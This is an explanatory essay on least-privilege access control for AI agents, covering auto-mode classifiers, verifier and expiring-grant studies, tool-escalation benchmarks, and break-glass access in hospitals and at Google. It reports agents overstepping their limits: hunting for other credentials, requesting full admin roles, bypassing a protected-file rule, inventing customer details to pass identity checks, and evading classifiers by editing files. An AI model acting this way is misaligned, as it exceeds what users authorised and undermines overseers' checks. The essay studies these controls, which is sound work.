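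In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already far from the frontier. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position.

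Even one mistake in a thousand moves would ruin a solution of this length, so several calls voted on each move. The software asked for more answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were too long or had the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. If each answer is right with probability *p*, the winner must lead by *k* votes and there are *s* steps, then the chance of a perfect solution is

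*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

This assumes that mistakes are independent and that each step has only one likely wrong answer. With *p* = 0.999, a million moves without voting would almost certainly contain an error. If each move must win by three votes, the chance of making no errors is about 99.9 per cent. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

Each call in the Hanoi puzzle needed only the text in its prompt, so it had no files or tools to misuse. PlanCraft's steps also depended on one another, but dividing the work among agents halved the success rate. That dependence alone therefore doesn't explain why teams fail. In the Hanoi puzzle, a short list of disk positions contains everything the next call needs, whereas an agent taking over a half-finished software repair needs to know what its predecessor tried, what failed and why.

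The puzzle is a favourable case in other ways too. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt and assumed that somebody had already defined the steps, because they wanted to test whether models could carry out instructions reliably, not work out what to do. They knew every correct move, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before starting the full run. Votes were easy to count because answers that agreed were identical, whereas two good repairs to a program may have almost no lines in common.

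Some paid work has steps that are known in advance. An insurer might process a million claims under the same rules, with a separate call for each check on each claim. But when every step is as exact as a Hanoi move, an ordinary program does the job more cheaply, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that such a program could solve their puzzle. Dividing the work among agents is more useful when the steps are fixed but each takes some judgement, such as reading a handwritten claim form. It offers little help with the slow-sending fault that Pinto's agent investigated for a week, because nobody could have defined the steps before finding the cause.

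### The coordinator's combined access

Suppose a job does divide neatly and each sub-agent gets exactly what it needs. Something still has to hand out the permissions. In Muruaga (2026), *Bounded Agents*, software outside the model gives each sub-agent only the access that its role allows and its delegator already holds. If *G*₀ is the coordinator's granted set and *R*ᵢ is what role *i* allows, then

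*G*ᵢ = *G*₀ ∩ *R*ᵢ

so a sub-agent can never reach more than the agent that created it. Muruaga proves a version of this that also covers limits on total damage, and it holds however long the chain of delegation becomes. If an attacker takes over a sub-agent, the harm stops at that sub-agent's limits.

The same rule has a less welcome consequence for the coordinator. Since every *G*ᵢ lies inside *G*₀,

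*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₖ ⊆ *G*₀

and the coordinator holds at least the combined access of all its sub-agents. In the satellite case, that is permission to read seven files. For a week of work on a company's software, it could be the code, the logs, the package registry and the release system. An attacker who misleads the coordinator gains nearly as much as one who misleads a single agent doing the whole job.

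A designer could let the coordinator assign access that it can't use itself. *From Procedures to Permissions* did this in its training tasks by marking some files as protected, so that the main agent had to send a sub-agent to read them. The later check found violations in 129 of the 4,413 records. In one, the main agent correctly gave a sub-agent a protected file of payment settings, then ran a shell command that read the file directly. Tighter enforcement would have blocked the command, but it wouldn't stop a coordinator from creating a sub-agent, giving it the file and asking for a full copy.

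Fixed roles offer more protection. A company could run a payments agent that pays only approved invoices, and let the coordinator send it requests but never change its limits. The coordinator could then trigger only payments that pass the checks. This arrangement departs from Muruaga's rule, because the payments agent holds access that the coordinator lacks. But somebody has to set up the role and its checks before the job starts, which again requires foresight.

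Doing without a coordinator isn't attractive either. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams of isolated agents succeeded 37.0 per cent of the time across the benchmarks, compared with 46.3 per cent for teams with a coordinator. Dividing the job also gives a coordinator with broad access some protection, because the sub-agents read most of the outside text. An instruction planted in that text can reach the coordinator only if a sub-agent includes it in a report, though nothing guarantees that the sub-agent will leave it out.

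### Permitted steps with an unauthorised result

Permission systems usually check one action at a time. Several sub-agents can each stay within their permissions while their actions add up to a result that nobody authorised and that the user would have refused as a single request. A single agent can also produce such a result, but splitting the job makes it harder to notice, because each sub-agent sees only its own part and its log looks ordinary.

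Narrowing each grant doesn't solve this, since the job may need every step. The check has to cover the whole job. In Muruaga's design, software outside the models records what all the agents have done and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Each sub-agent inherits these prohibitions and can't remove them.

Muruaga's proof that no forbidden combination will occur covers only the combinations on the list. Because the list specifies which combinations of permitted actions are forbidden, it has the weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder saw in such lists. The checks also block some legitimate work. Across 949 pairings of AgentDojo tasks with attacks, Muruaga's full system lowered the share of users' tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The full system includes other checks, such as whether an action fits the declared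 purpose of the job, so it is unknown how much of the drop comes from prohibiting combinations.

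## Granting and withdrawing access while the agent works

A fixed plan, a predicted permission list and a team of sub-agents with set roles all require somebody to anticipate the access a job will need. The main response to the objection that nobody can do this is to start the agent with little access and add more when a step requires it. If the system also withdraws each privilege afterwards, this is called just-in-time access. This approach would have suited the failing build, which needed only one small request. It works only if a person or program answers each request promptly and well.

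### Asking a person

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a rate of 97 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude asked them to approve, so they do object when they have a whole plan to consider.

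Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than if they had been working on their own code, and Anthropic was comparing them with its own product. Still, the decline suggests that human approval is least effective at protecting long jobs.

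Frequent requests can also lead people to grant broad access under a policy that started narrow, much as the engineer might have pasted in her own registry credential to save time. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. Many of these rules allowed practically anything, for example by permitting every Python program.

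### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, lets most actions run and uses a language model to check the rest. By 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check.
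2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them later in version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could talk it into a bad decision, or the tools' results, which could contain a prompt injection.
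4. A quick first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage that reasons before answering.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the job.

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

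| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised in an attempt to finish the job. For example, one agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The classifier's 17 per cent miss rate represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

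At a rate of 0.4 per cent, a job with 5,000 calls like those in the sample would have about 20 calls wrongly blocked on average. That is enough that a person would have to step in again, which auto mode was supposed to make unnecessary.

Auto mode did much better than the paid testers, blocking 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. But *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites an outside test in which auto mode missed up to 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped. In that test, 36.8 per cent of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. An agent can sometimes edit a file to make a change that the classifier would have blocked as a command. The tests also used different actions, which may explain much of the gap. The testers saw obviously dangerous commands, whereas an overeager action is often dangerous only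 because the user didn't ask for it.

Auto mode also leaves *G* wide. Unless the user also turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can reach whatever the user's account can reach, and the classifier only checks how the agent uses that access. If the classifier misses a harmful command, no narrower permission stops it.

OpenAI's Codex starts with a firmer limit, disabling the network by default (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Shall We Approve?*). It also has its own automatic approver, called Auto-review. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19.03 per cent with full access. But even with no approver, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average,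 so most of the difference between the products came from the models. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### Judging a command by what it does

An approver that reads only the text of a command can't always tell what the command will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, so the same command removes the build folder in one project and the source code and its whole history in another.

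The Caper system runs each command before approving it. The software saves a copy of the agent's container (an isolated environment for programs), runs the command in the original and records which files it read or changed and which connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the software keeps the result. Otherwise, the software restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

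Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites an important file. Harm occurred in 7.8 per cent of these tasks under Caper and in 35.3 to 94.1 per cent under six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0 per cent of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On another 682 tasks with a wider range of dangers, Caper's harm rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with at least 14.8 per cent for the others. The team ran each task once per system, but the gaps are large.

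With this approach, the approver needs much less foresight, because they learn what a command needs and does by watching it run. But restoring a copy can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so Caper's container has no network access. This makes it, like a disposable machine, poorly suited to work on a live database.

### How length multiplies requests

Let *p* be the chance that a step needs access the agent doesn't have, and let *n* be the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that a job finishes without any request is

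(1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the average number of requests is *np*. For a job of 200 steps:

| Chance that a step needs new access | Jobs that finish without a request | Average requests per job |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 0.2 |

The agent's needs probably come in clusters, as they do for a permission list, so more jobs would finish without a request than if the needs were independent, as assumed here. Access that the agent keeps after one step may also cover later steps. Withdrawing it promptly leads to more requests, because the agent must ask again.

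A request is also much less serious than a failure. If each request takes five minutes to answer during working hours, four would delay a job by 20 minutes, but at two in the morning the first could stop it until somebody wakes up. Pinto's database agent had a similar problem whenever it needed a person to run a query. Suppose that people or software answer nearly every request quickly, but wrongly refuse one in 20, which ends the job. With *p* at 2 per cent, each step has a 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent, chance of ending the job. About 82 per cent of 200-step jobs would then survive, even though only 1.8 per cent would make no requests. About 14 per cent of 2,000-step jobs would survive. Long jobs can therefore tolerate many requests, provided that very few are wrongly refused.

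Companies that use auto mode report some benefit from removing the waits. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's agent used to stall on work across several code repositories while it waited for permission to open folders, and that work now runs without interruption. Auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of that team's sessions. Anthropic also says that business users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, but those who chose to turn it on may already have been heavier users.

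### What a refusal does to the rest of the job

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when software checks every action in a task with many turns. The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, such as changing a booking. A verifier checked each proposed action against the company's rules, and the agent could revise a rejected action up to three times. The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier had the full rules.

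| Model and work | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Completed without breaking a rule, verifier | Tokens used, compared with no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

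The verifier more than doubled token use in most cases and barely changed how many tasks the agents completed. GPT-OSS-20B broke a rule in nearly all of its successful runs, with or without the verifier. In the shop tasks, the model often made up customer details to get past the identity check.

Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recovered from a block, at best about one time in five. But these small models rarely completed a task in any case, and the blocks themselves seem to have done little harm. In runs with a verifier, agents succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time when the verifier had rejected something and 21.3 per cent when it hadn't (leaving out runs in which a tool also returned an error).

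The evidence that the trade-offs depend on task length is weaker than the paper's subtitle ("horizon dependent") suggests. Checking delayed the agents at first. After five turns, GPT-OSS-20B had completed 16.0 per cent of airline tasks without a verifier and 9.3 per cent with one, but by turn 20 the difference had disappeared. In a separate experiment on the shop tasks, raising the limit from 30 turns to 80 produced no further successes. These results show how much extra time helps on the same tasks, but not whether checking does more damage to long tasks than to short ones. Conversations of 15 to 30 turns are also far shorter than a day's work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the certainty of the verifier tax as "Very Low" because nobody has independently replicated it.

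### Grants that expire

Most approval systems control when access begins and leave it in place until the job ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which also controls when access stops.

Suppose a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and pass the setting to a second. Somebody first writes a contract that lets the agent edit the first file from the start and request access to the second, but forbids it to read unrelated notes on packaging. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO issues a temporary handle that allows only specific operations on that file. Once the tests pass, the handle stops working, and the agent needs a new grant to open the file again, even if it remembers the file's name.

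Santos-Grueiro tested this on 37 short coding tasks, most of which required access beyond the initial grant. The model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, attempted each task five times.

| Access | Attempts that completed the task | Attempts that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | 97% | 92% |
| Initial access only | 21% | 100% |
| Initial access plus expiring grants | 87% | 100% |

When the agent could ask for more access, it completed most of the work that its narrow initial access had prevented. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the access granted was still too narrow, or because the contract hadn't made the necessary access available on request.

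Expiring grants can cause tasks to fail. In a further test on real code repositories, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with expiring grants and all 42 when the same grants lasted for the whole job. Some contracts ended a grant too early or provided no trusted way to renew it, and some agents didn't ask for access again. In the main test on those repositories, however, agents completed all 14 tasks under every arrangement. The benefit of expiry is that an attacker can't exploit access the agent no longer has. In six cases, an agent used its access properly and then received a planted instruction to use it again. PORTICO prevented all six misuses, which grants lasting for the whole job had allowed.

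These tasks allowed the agent about six actions each, so they can't show how often grants would expire too early in a job that lasts for days. They also required someone to decide in advance what access the agent could get. Let *G*(*t*) be the access the agent holds at time *t*, and *V* everything the contract would ever let it hold. Expiry keeps *G*(*t*) small for most of the job, but the agent can finish only if *N* ⊆ *V*. For the failing build, the contract would have had to list the rounding package as something the agent could request. The contract's author wouldn't have needed to know whether or when the agent would need it, and could have let the agent request any package in the registry individually, at much less risk than granting the whole registry at once. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write.

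### A price on access

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a way to make *V* broad without making access easy to accumulate. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request anything in *V*, but holding access above the baseline uses up a budget, and larger increases use it up faster.

In the worked example, each permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The software adds up the weights of the extra permissions and multiplies the total by

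*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. The example forbids one agent from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to change or send things outside. An agent with one of these three has *s* = 1.5, and an agent with two has *s* = 3. The software refuses any request that would complete the combination, whatever budget remains. Repeated requests also raise the cost, so an agent stuck in a loop soon runs out.

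The example is another failing build. The agent has already read public comments, which count as untrusted text, so permission to read the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to change the public code would raise the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent sees these rates before it chooses. It reads for six minutes, requests write access, makes the repair and gives up both permissions six minutes later, having used 93 units. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

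Long jobs are difficult under this budget, which holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. An agent that uses 12 a minute would exhaust it in about 86 minutes (600 ÷ 7), even before any surcharge for repeated requests, and the owner would then have to top it up. An owner who expects a week of programming would do better to include write access to that repository in the baseline, and the proposal includes a review that suggests such changes when an agent keeps needing the same permission. According to the proposal, the fixed prohibition could also block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository after reading outside comments. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how many tasks agents would complete under this scheme.

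### Whether agents ask for more than they need

Just-in-time access limits an agent only if its requests are modest or somebody refuses excessive ones. Anthropic describes an internal case in which a user wanted read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a person who approves 97 per cent of requests might have allowed it.

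*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this tendency with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. For example, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools return a temporary error at first, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent called a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

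In the test mentioned earlier, 6 of 11 models exceeded 30 per cent. The rate was 64.9 per cent for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10 per cent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate rose sharply after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in another 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. An agent that starts with narrow access will meet many errors, and it has to distinguish a missing permission from a server that is briefly unavailable. These results suggest that some agents would respond to the unavailable server by asking for administrator access.

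None of these 11 models is at the frontier now, but greater capability alone may not solve the problem. Some 2026 frontier models also did not reliably stay within their authorised scope, including in a test of ten models that Tu and Tu cite.

### Teaching agents restraint

An agent may choose a powerful tool because it doesn't know how powerful the tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) adds a short label to each tool in ToolPrivBench, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". This tests one part of the elastic proposal, which Parkinson also co-wrote. The agent can see each tool's rating, but no software enforces it.

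Eight models were tested on all 544 scenarios. On the model that improved most, labels describing each tool's privileges halved the rate of needless escalation, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. Labels that gave each tool's response time had no such effect, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed escalation. The agent tried all three ordinary tools, got a temporary error from each, and then used a powerful tool, although retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked.

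Combining the labels with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better, raising the share of scenarios that the agent completed without a powerful tool on seven of the eight models. In the best case the share rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent, so in nearly half the scenarios the agent still used a powerful tool or didn't finish. A company would also need a trustworthy source for the labels, because an attacker who writes a tool's description could give the tool a low price.

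Training can have a deeper effect on whether agents use more access than they need. Yang and colleagues report that training models to prefer less powerful tools when those are sufficient substantially reduced needless escalation, with little loss of general ability. Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 1,500 synthetic tasks that involved typing commands and calling tools. They rewarded it for completing the task and penalised it for using more authority than the task required.

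On 500 other tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.4 to 98.5 per cent. Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks. Successes with excess authority fell from 4.6 to 0.8 per cent of attempts, which accounts for only about 4 of the 34 points. The result comes from the best of three training runs, which Tu and Tu chose partly using tasks from the same test set. On that smaller set of tasks, the other two runs reached about 86 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the untrained model.

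After training, the model used less authority and completed more work, which suggests that restraint need not make an agent less useful. But longer jobs create more opportunities for error, just as they create more requests. If a job consisted of 100 tasks like these and the errors were independent, the trained model would exceed its authority at least once in about 55 per cent of jobs. Tu and Tu therefore recommend using the training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, which can still stop the agent when it tries to exceed its authority.

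## People with narrow access and an emergency override

Some employers have spent decades fitting permission checks to skilled human work that is hard to predict. Hospital staff mostly need to read patients' records, while the engineers who run Google's data centres need to change live systems. Both workplaces limit normal access and add an emergency override, also called break-glass access, which lets an authorised person exceed their normal access at once. The system logs each use so that somebody can review it. In its simplest form, the override needs no prior approval, unlike the just-in-time grants that agents request.

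### Two ways round the rules in Norwegian hospitals

Unlike most safety-critical systems, hospital records systems allow access when in doubt, because a doctor who can't see a patient's allergies may do more harm than one who sees too much. Hystad's (2014) master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, explains how Norwegian hospitals manage access to electronic patient records.

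Normal access depends mainly on a person's role and department, but patients move between departments. A diagnosis may change several times as test results arrive, and each change can send the patient to staff who have no standing access to the record. The records systems therefore offer two exceptions:

- The *routine exception* is for access that is lawful and normal for the job but that the rules failed to cover.
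- The *emergency override* is for real emergencies. Staff usually have to give a reason and retype their password. They may see only part of the record, and the access expires.

Hystad reports figures from a study by Lillian Røstad of eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the routine exception 54,096 times, for 17 per cent of all record accesses. They used the emergency override 67 times. (Hystad gives this as 0.07 per cent of accesses, which doesn't fit the other figures, but either way it was fewer than one access in a thousand.)

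*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) had also found from a hospital's logs that exceptions were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Another paper, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45 per cent of users had done so. The paper calls this emergency access, but staff in the eight hospitals used the true emergency override so rarely that most of these cases were probably routine work.

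### Missing rules or unforeseeable needs

Heavy use of an emergency override could mean that nobody could have foreseen what staff would need, or that the ordinary access rules were badly written. The reasons staff give for using it can help distinguish the two.

A large teaching hospital in Buenos Aires collected such reasons. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, by Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, analysed 20.5 million accesses at the hospital between July 2013 and June 2014. The hospital's rules let some users open a record without explanation, such as a doctor who had seen the outpatient in the past 180 days. Anyone else had to choose a reason from a list or type one, and the record then opened.

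The rules covered 85 per cent of accesses. For the rest, staff typed their own reason about 1.06 million times. Nutrition staff accounted for 19 per cent of the typed reasons, referrals for 12 per cent and billing for 12 per cent. All three are routine hospital work, so at least 43 per cent of the typed reasons pointed to foreseeable needs. Alassia and colleagues used the typed reasons to add rules for the next phase of the project.

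Another 52 per cent of the typed reasons were nonsense or unclear abbreviations, so they can't show whether anyone could have foreseen the need. Nobody checked the other reasons either. Staff typed far fewer reasons in the second half of the year, perhaps because they had learned that selecting "patient under my care" took only two clicks. At Rikshospitalet, a large Oslo hospital, a third of the most frequent users of the routine exception didn't choose their reason deliberately, according to a project that Hystad cites.

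Access rules can be improved without predicting every patient's treatment. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access should follow the process of care, even though that process is often unpredictable. Norway's standard for patient records applies a similar idea, called decision-based access. In its fictional example, a surgeon decides that a patient should have a check-up a year after an operation, and records what information the check-up will require without needing to know who will do it. A year later, a different doctor opens the record by selecting that check-up.

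This worked less well at Sørlandet hospital, which introduced decision-based access in 2012. The software couldn't match all the ways staff worked, and staff found the exceptions cumbersome, so the hospital granted wider access than it had intended.

The 67 emergency uses are the best estimate here of how many needs were unforeseen. The true number may be higher, because a doctor in a hurry could have used the routine exception instead. But the figure suggests that most exceptions in those hospitals were part of everyday work, which better rules could have covered.

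### Reviewing what people did

An override protects patients' privacy only if somebody reviews its use. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, Norwegian guidance, says that hospitals must document the justification each time staff grant themselves emergency access, and follow it up as a departure from normal practice. If each review took five minutes, the 67 emergency uses would take less than six hours a month, but the 54,096 routine exceptions would take about 4,500 hours, the full-time work of 28 people. Reviewers can keep up only if the ordinary access rules cover most routine work.

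*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian thesis, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. A large hospital could not review every exception, and reviewing even a few per cent would be a very large job. Software can reduce the number of accesses people have to review. In a pilot that Hystad describes, a program searched about 7.3 million record accesses for suspicious patterns and gave 150 of them an especially high score. The hospital passed 29 to department managers. The pilot does not show how much misuse the program missed.

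Logging also changes what people do. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1 per cent of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the system would record it. In another, 14.7 per cent agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading such information. So personal accountability probably deters some snooping, but it can also harm care. This harm is part of the lost value *qv* in the earlier rule for weighing a restriction, even though the system never refused anyone.

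### How Google replaced direct access

Google's engineers once managed servers mainly through SSH, a program that opens a command line on a distant machine. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, 2020), a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, explains that an engineer usually wants to do something well defined, such as install a package or restart a program, but the command line offers almost everything the operating system can do. The chapter recommends replacing the command line with small tools that each do one job, so that a company can grant permission for that job alone.

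Google calls its version of this approach Zero Touch Prod. Under its rule, automation must make each change to a live system, software must check the change in advance, or a person must make it through an audited override. Google (2024), in *How Google protects its production services*, describes how far the company has applied this to SSH:

| Type of work | What engineers use now |
|---|---|
| A few precisely defined commands | A narrow tool for that purpose |
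| Commands that the team can't list in advance | A "safe proxy", which checks and records each command |
| The hardest debugging of low-level infrastructure | A command line, after a second person approves |
| Recovery when the controls have locked everyone out | A command line without approval, using keys that Google stores offline |

Critics of least privilege emphasise the case in the second row. Some of Google's teams can't say beforehand which commands they will need, so the company decides on each command individually. The proxy can consider the command's details, the reason for it and how often people have run such commands. If the team's written procedures don't cover a failure, an engineer can still run the necessary commands after a colleague approves them.

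Only a few teams keep a command line for regular work, but these exceptions are important because their engineers debug problems for which even the safe proxies are impractical. Google still requires a second person to approve each session, but that person does so without knowing every command the engineer will run.

### A routine change and an emergency

Suppose an engineer needs to change a configuration file on a group of web servers. In the process that Barrett and colleagues recommend, the change goes through four steps:

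1. The engineer puts the new file in version control, and a colleague reviews it.
2. Automation sends the file to a few servers.
3. A small tool on each server checks the file and restarts the web server.
4. If those servers stay healthy, the automation gradually updates the others and keeps checking.

The tool can only accept a file, check it and restart the server. If the automation had general SSH access instead, a fault in the automation could stop every web server, and an attacker who took control of it could read any data the web server can read. The narrow tool also leaves a better record, since a copy of the file shows everything the caller sent.

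A harmful file could still do damage, so a separate system can sign each approved file to prevent an attacker who controls the automation from substituting another. A second system can limit how many servers change at once. The tool's permissions are narrow partly because other software controls what passes through it, and that software takes time to build.

Now suppose the file passes every check but makes the servers fail hours later, and restoring the old file doesn't help. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no prepared tool may cover the steps of an emergency repair, because a change can go wrong in so many ways. Google's accounts suggest how an engineer would proceed:

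1. The engineer asks for temporary membership of the role that controls the service, and refers to the emergency in the request. The membership typically lasts less than a day.
2. A colleague approves it.
3. The engineer sends a command through the proxy, for example to stop the faulty program. The proxy logs the command and checks that the engineer belongs to the right group. If the command is risky, it waits for another person's approval before running it.
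4. After the repair, reviewers examine what happened and consider whether a new tool could prevent the next override.

The approval system can also fail during an emergency. In *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) write that an engineer can then contact the team that runs the system, or request permission to act alone and give a reason. That request should alert the security staff. If the proxy is down, the engineer can request temporary membership of a group with direct access.

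This process may still be too slow for failures as urgent as the payment outage in the earlier example. Google says that temporary access to its most sensitive roles is "exceedingly rare", but it doesn't give a number or report how long engineers wait for access. Its published descriptions show that engineers can run very large services with little standing access, but not how much slower their work becomes.

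### How many outages this could prevent

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka explain that Google set criteria for which outages the project might have affected, applied them to a sample of written reviews and extrapolated to the rest. In one of their scenarios, an engineer means to shut down a service on an idle group of machines, but mistypes the group's name and shuts it down on a group that is serving customers.

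The figure is a judgement about what would have happened, not a comparison of similar teams with and without the controls. It also covers more than least privilege, because Zero Touch Prod includes limits on the speed of changes and automatic safety checks. Google doesn't say how many of the prevented outages would be due to each type of control. Czapiński and Wolafka report that the savings from fewer outages were much larger than the cost of adopting the system, but give neither amount.

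They also show why a small risk matters when many people have dangerous access. Suppose each engineer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one outage among *n* engineers is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each engineer independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an outage, the chance that at least one does is about 1.4 per cent for a team of 14 and 75 per cent for 1,400 engineers. A company that runs 1,400 agents with the same access can't assume their mistakes are independent, because copies of one model may make the same mistake for the same reason. Outages could then be less frequent, but many could happen at once.

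### Broad grants are weak evidence of broad need

Google's history with SSH shows why the access people hold is a poor guide to what their work requires. According to Google, engineers kept direct access to machines partly for debugging and disaster recovery, and partly because it helped them learn how the system worked. Learning this way is useful to the engineers, but no particular job requires it. Most of them have since lost that access on live machines, and the company still runs its services. Many of them did need SSH before narrower tools existed, though, so some of the apparent need for broad access may come from a lack of such tools.

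Hospitals provide similar evidence. Norway's health regulator, Helsetilsynet, inspected two large hospital trusts in 2006 and found that staff without a legitimate need could read confidential records. Its report, *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*, attributes this partly to software that couldn't apply the restrictions the law required. The trusts also hadn't fully used the controls they had. Neither reason suggests that the staff's work required such wide access.

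A company can look for the same problem in a cloud account by comparing the permissions the account holds with those it has used, according to its logs. If the account used only a few, it had more access than its work required during that period. But an unused permission may still be necessary. An engineer may go two years without restoring a backup and then need to do it within minutes. An override suits such a permission well, because the need is foreseeable but rare.

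Some broad access is deliberate. Barrett and colleagues say that giving engineers read access to most of the company's source code carries some risk but lets them learn and fix faults outside their normal roles. They recommend stricter limits for sensitive data and for powerful changes. This resembles the broad read access and narrow write access that suited agents diagnosing live faults.

### What an agent can take over from these systems

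Google notes that its proxies are useful whether the client is a person, automation or both. An agent could therefore use the same small tools as a person, with the same limits and logs. Each new tool would also reduce how often anyone needed an override.

The override itself is harder to give to an agent, because it relies on the judgement of whoever uses it and on holding them accountable later. A doctor has to decide whether a patient is in danger, and an engineer whether the ordinary tools are too slow. Some of the agents Yang and colleagues tested made a similar decision badly, switching to a more powerful tool after a temporary error.

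Accountability also works differently for agents. Barrett and colleagues point out that an employee who attempts something malicious risks disciplinary action, and that teammates are well placed to notice when someone keeps opening things they don't need. The Norwegian surveys suggest that staff do think about the log. An agent has no job to lose, so a later review probably won't deter it, though people can use the review to fix the agent or its permissions. The person who set the agent to work can still be held accountable, but may be asleep when it uses the override.

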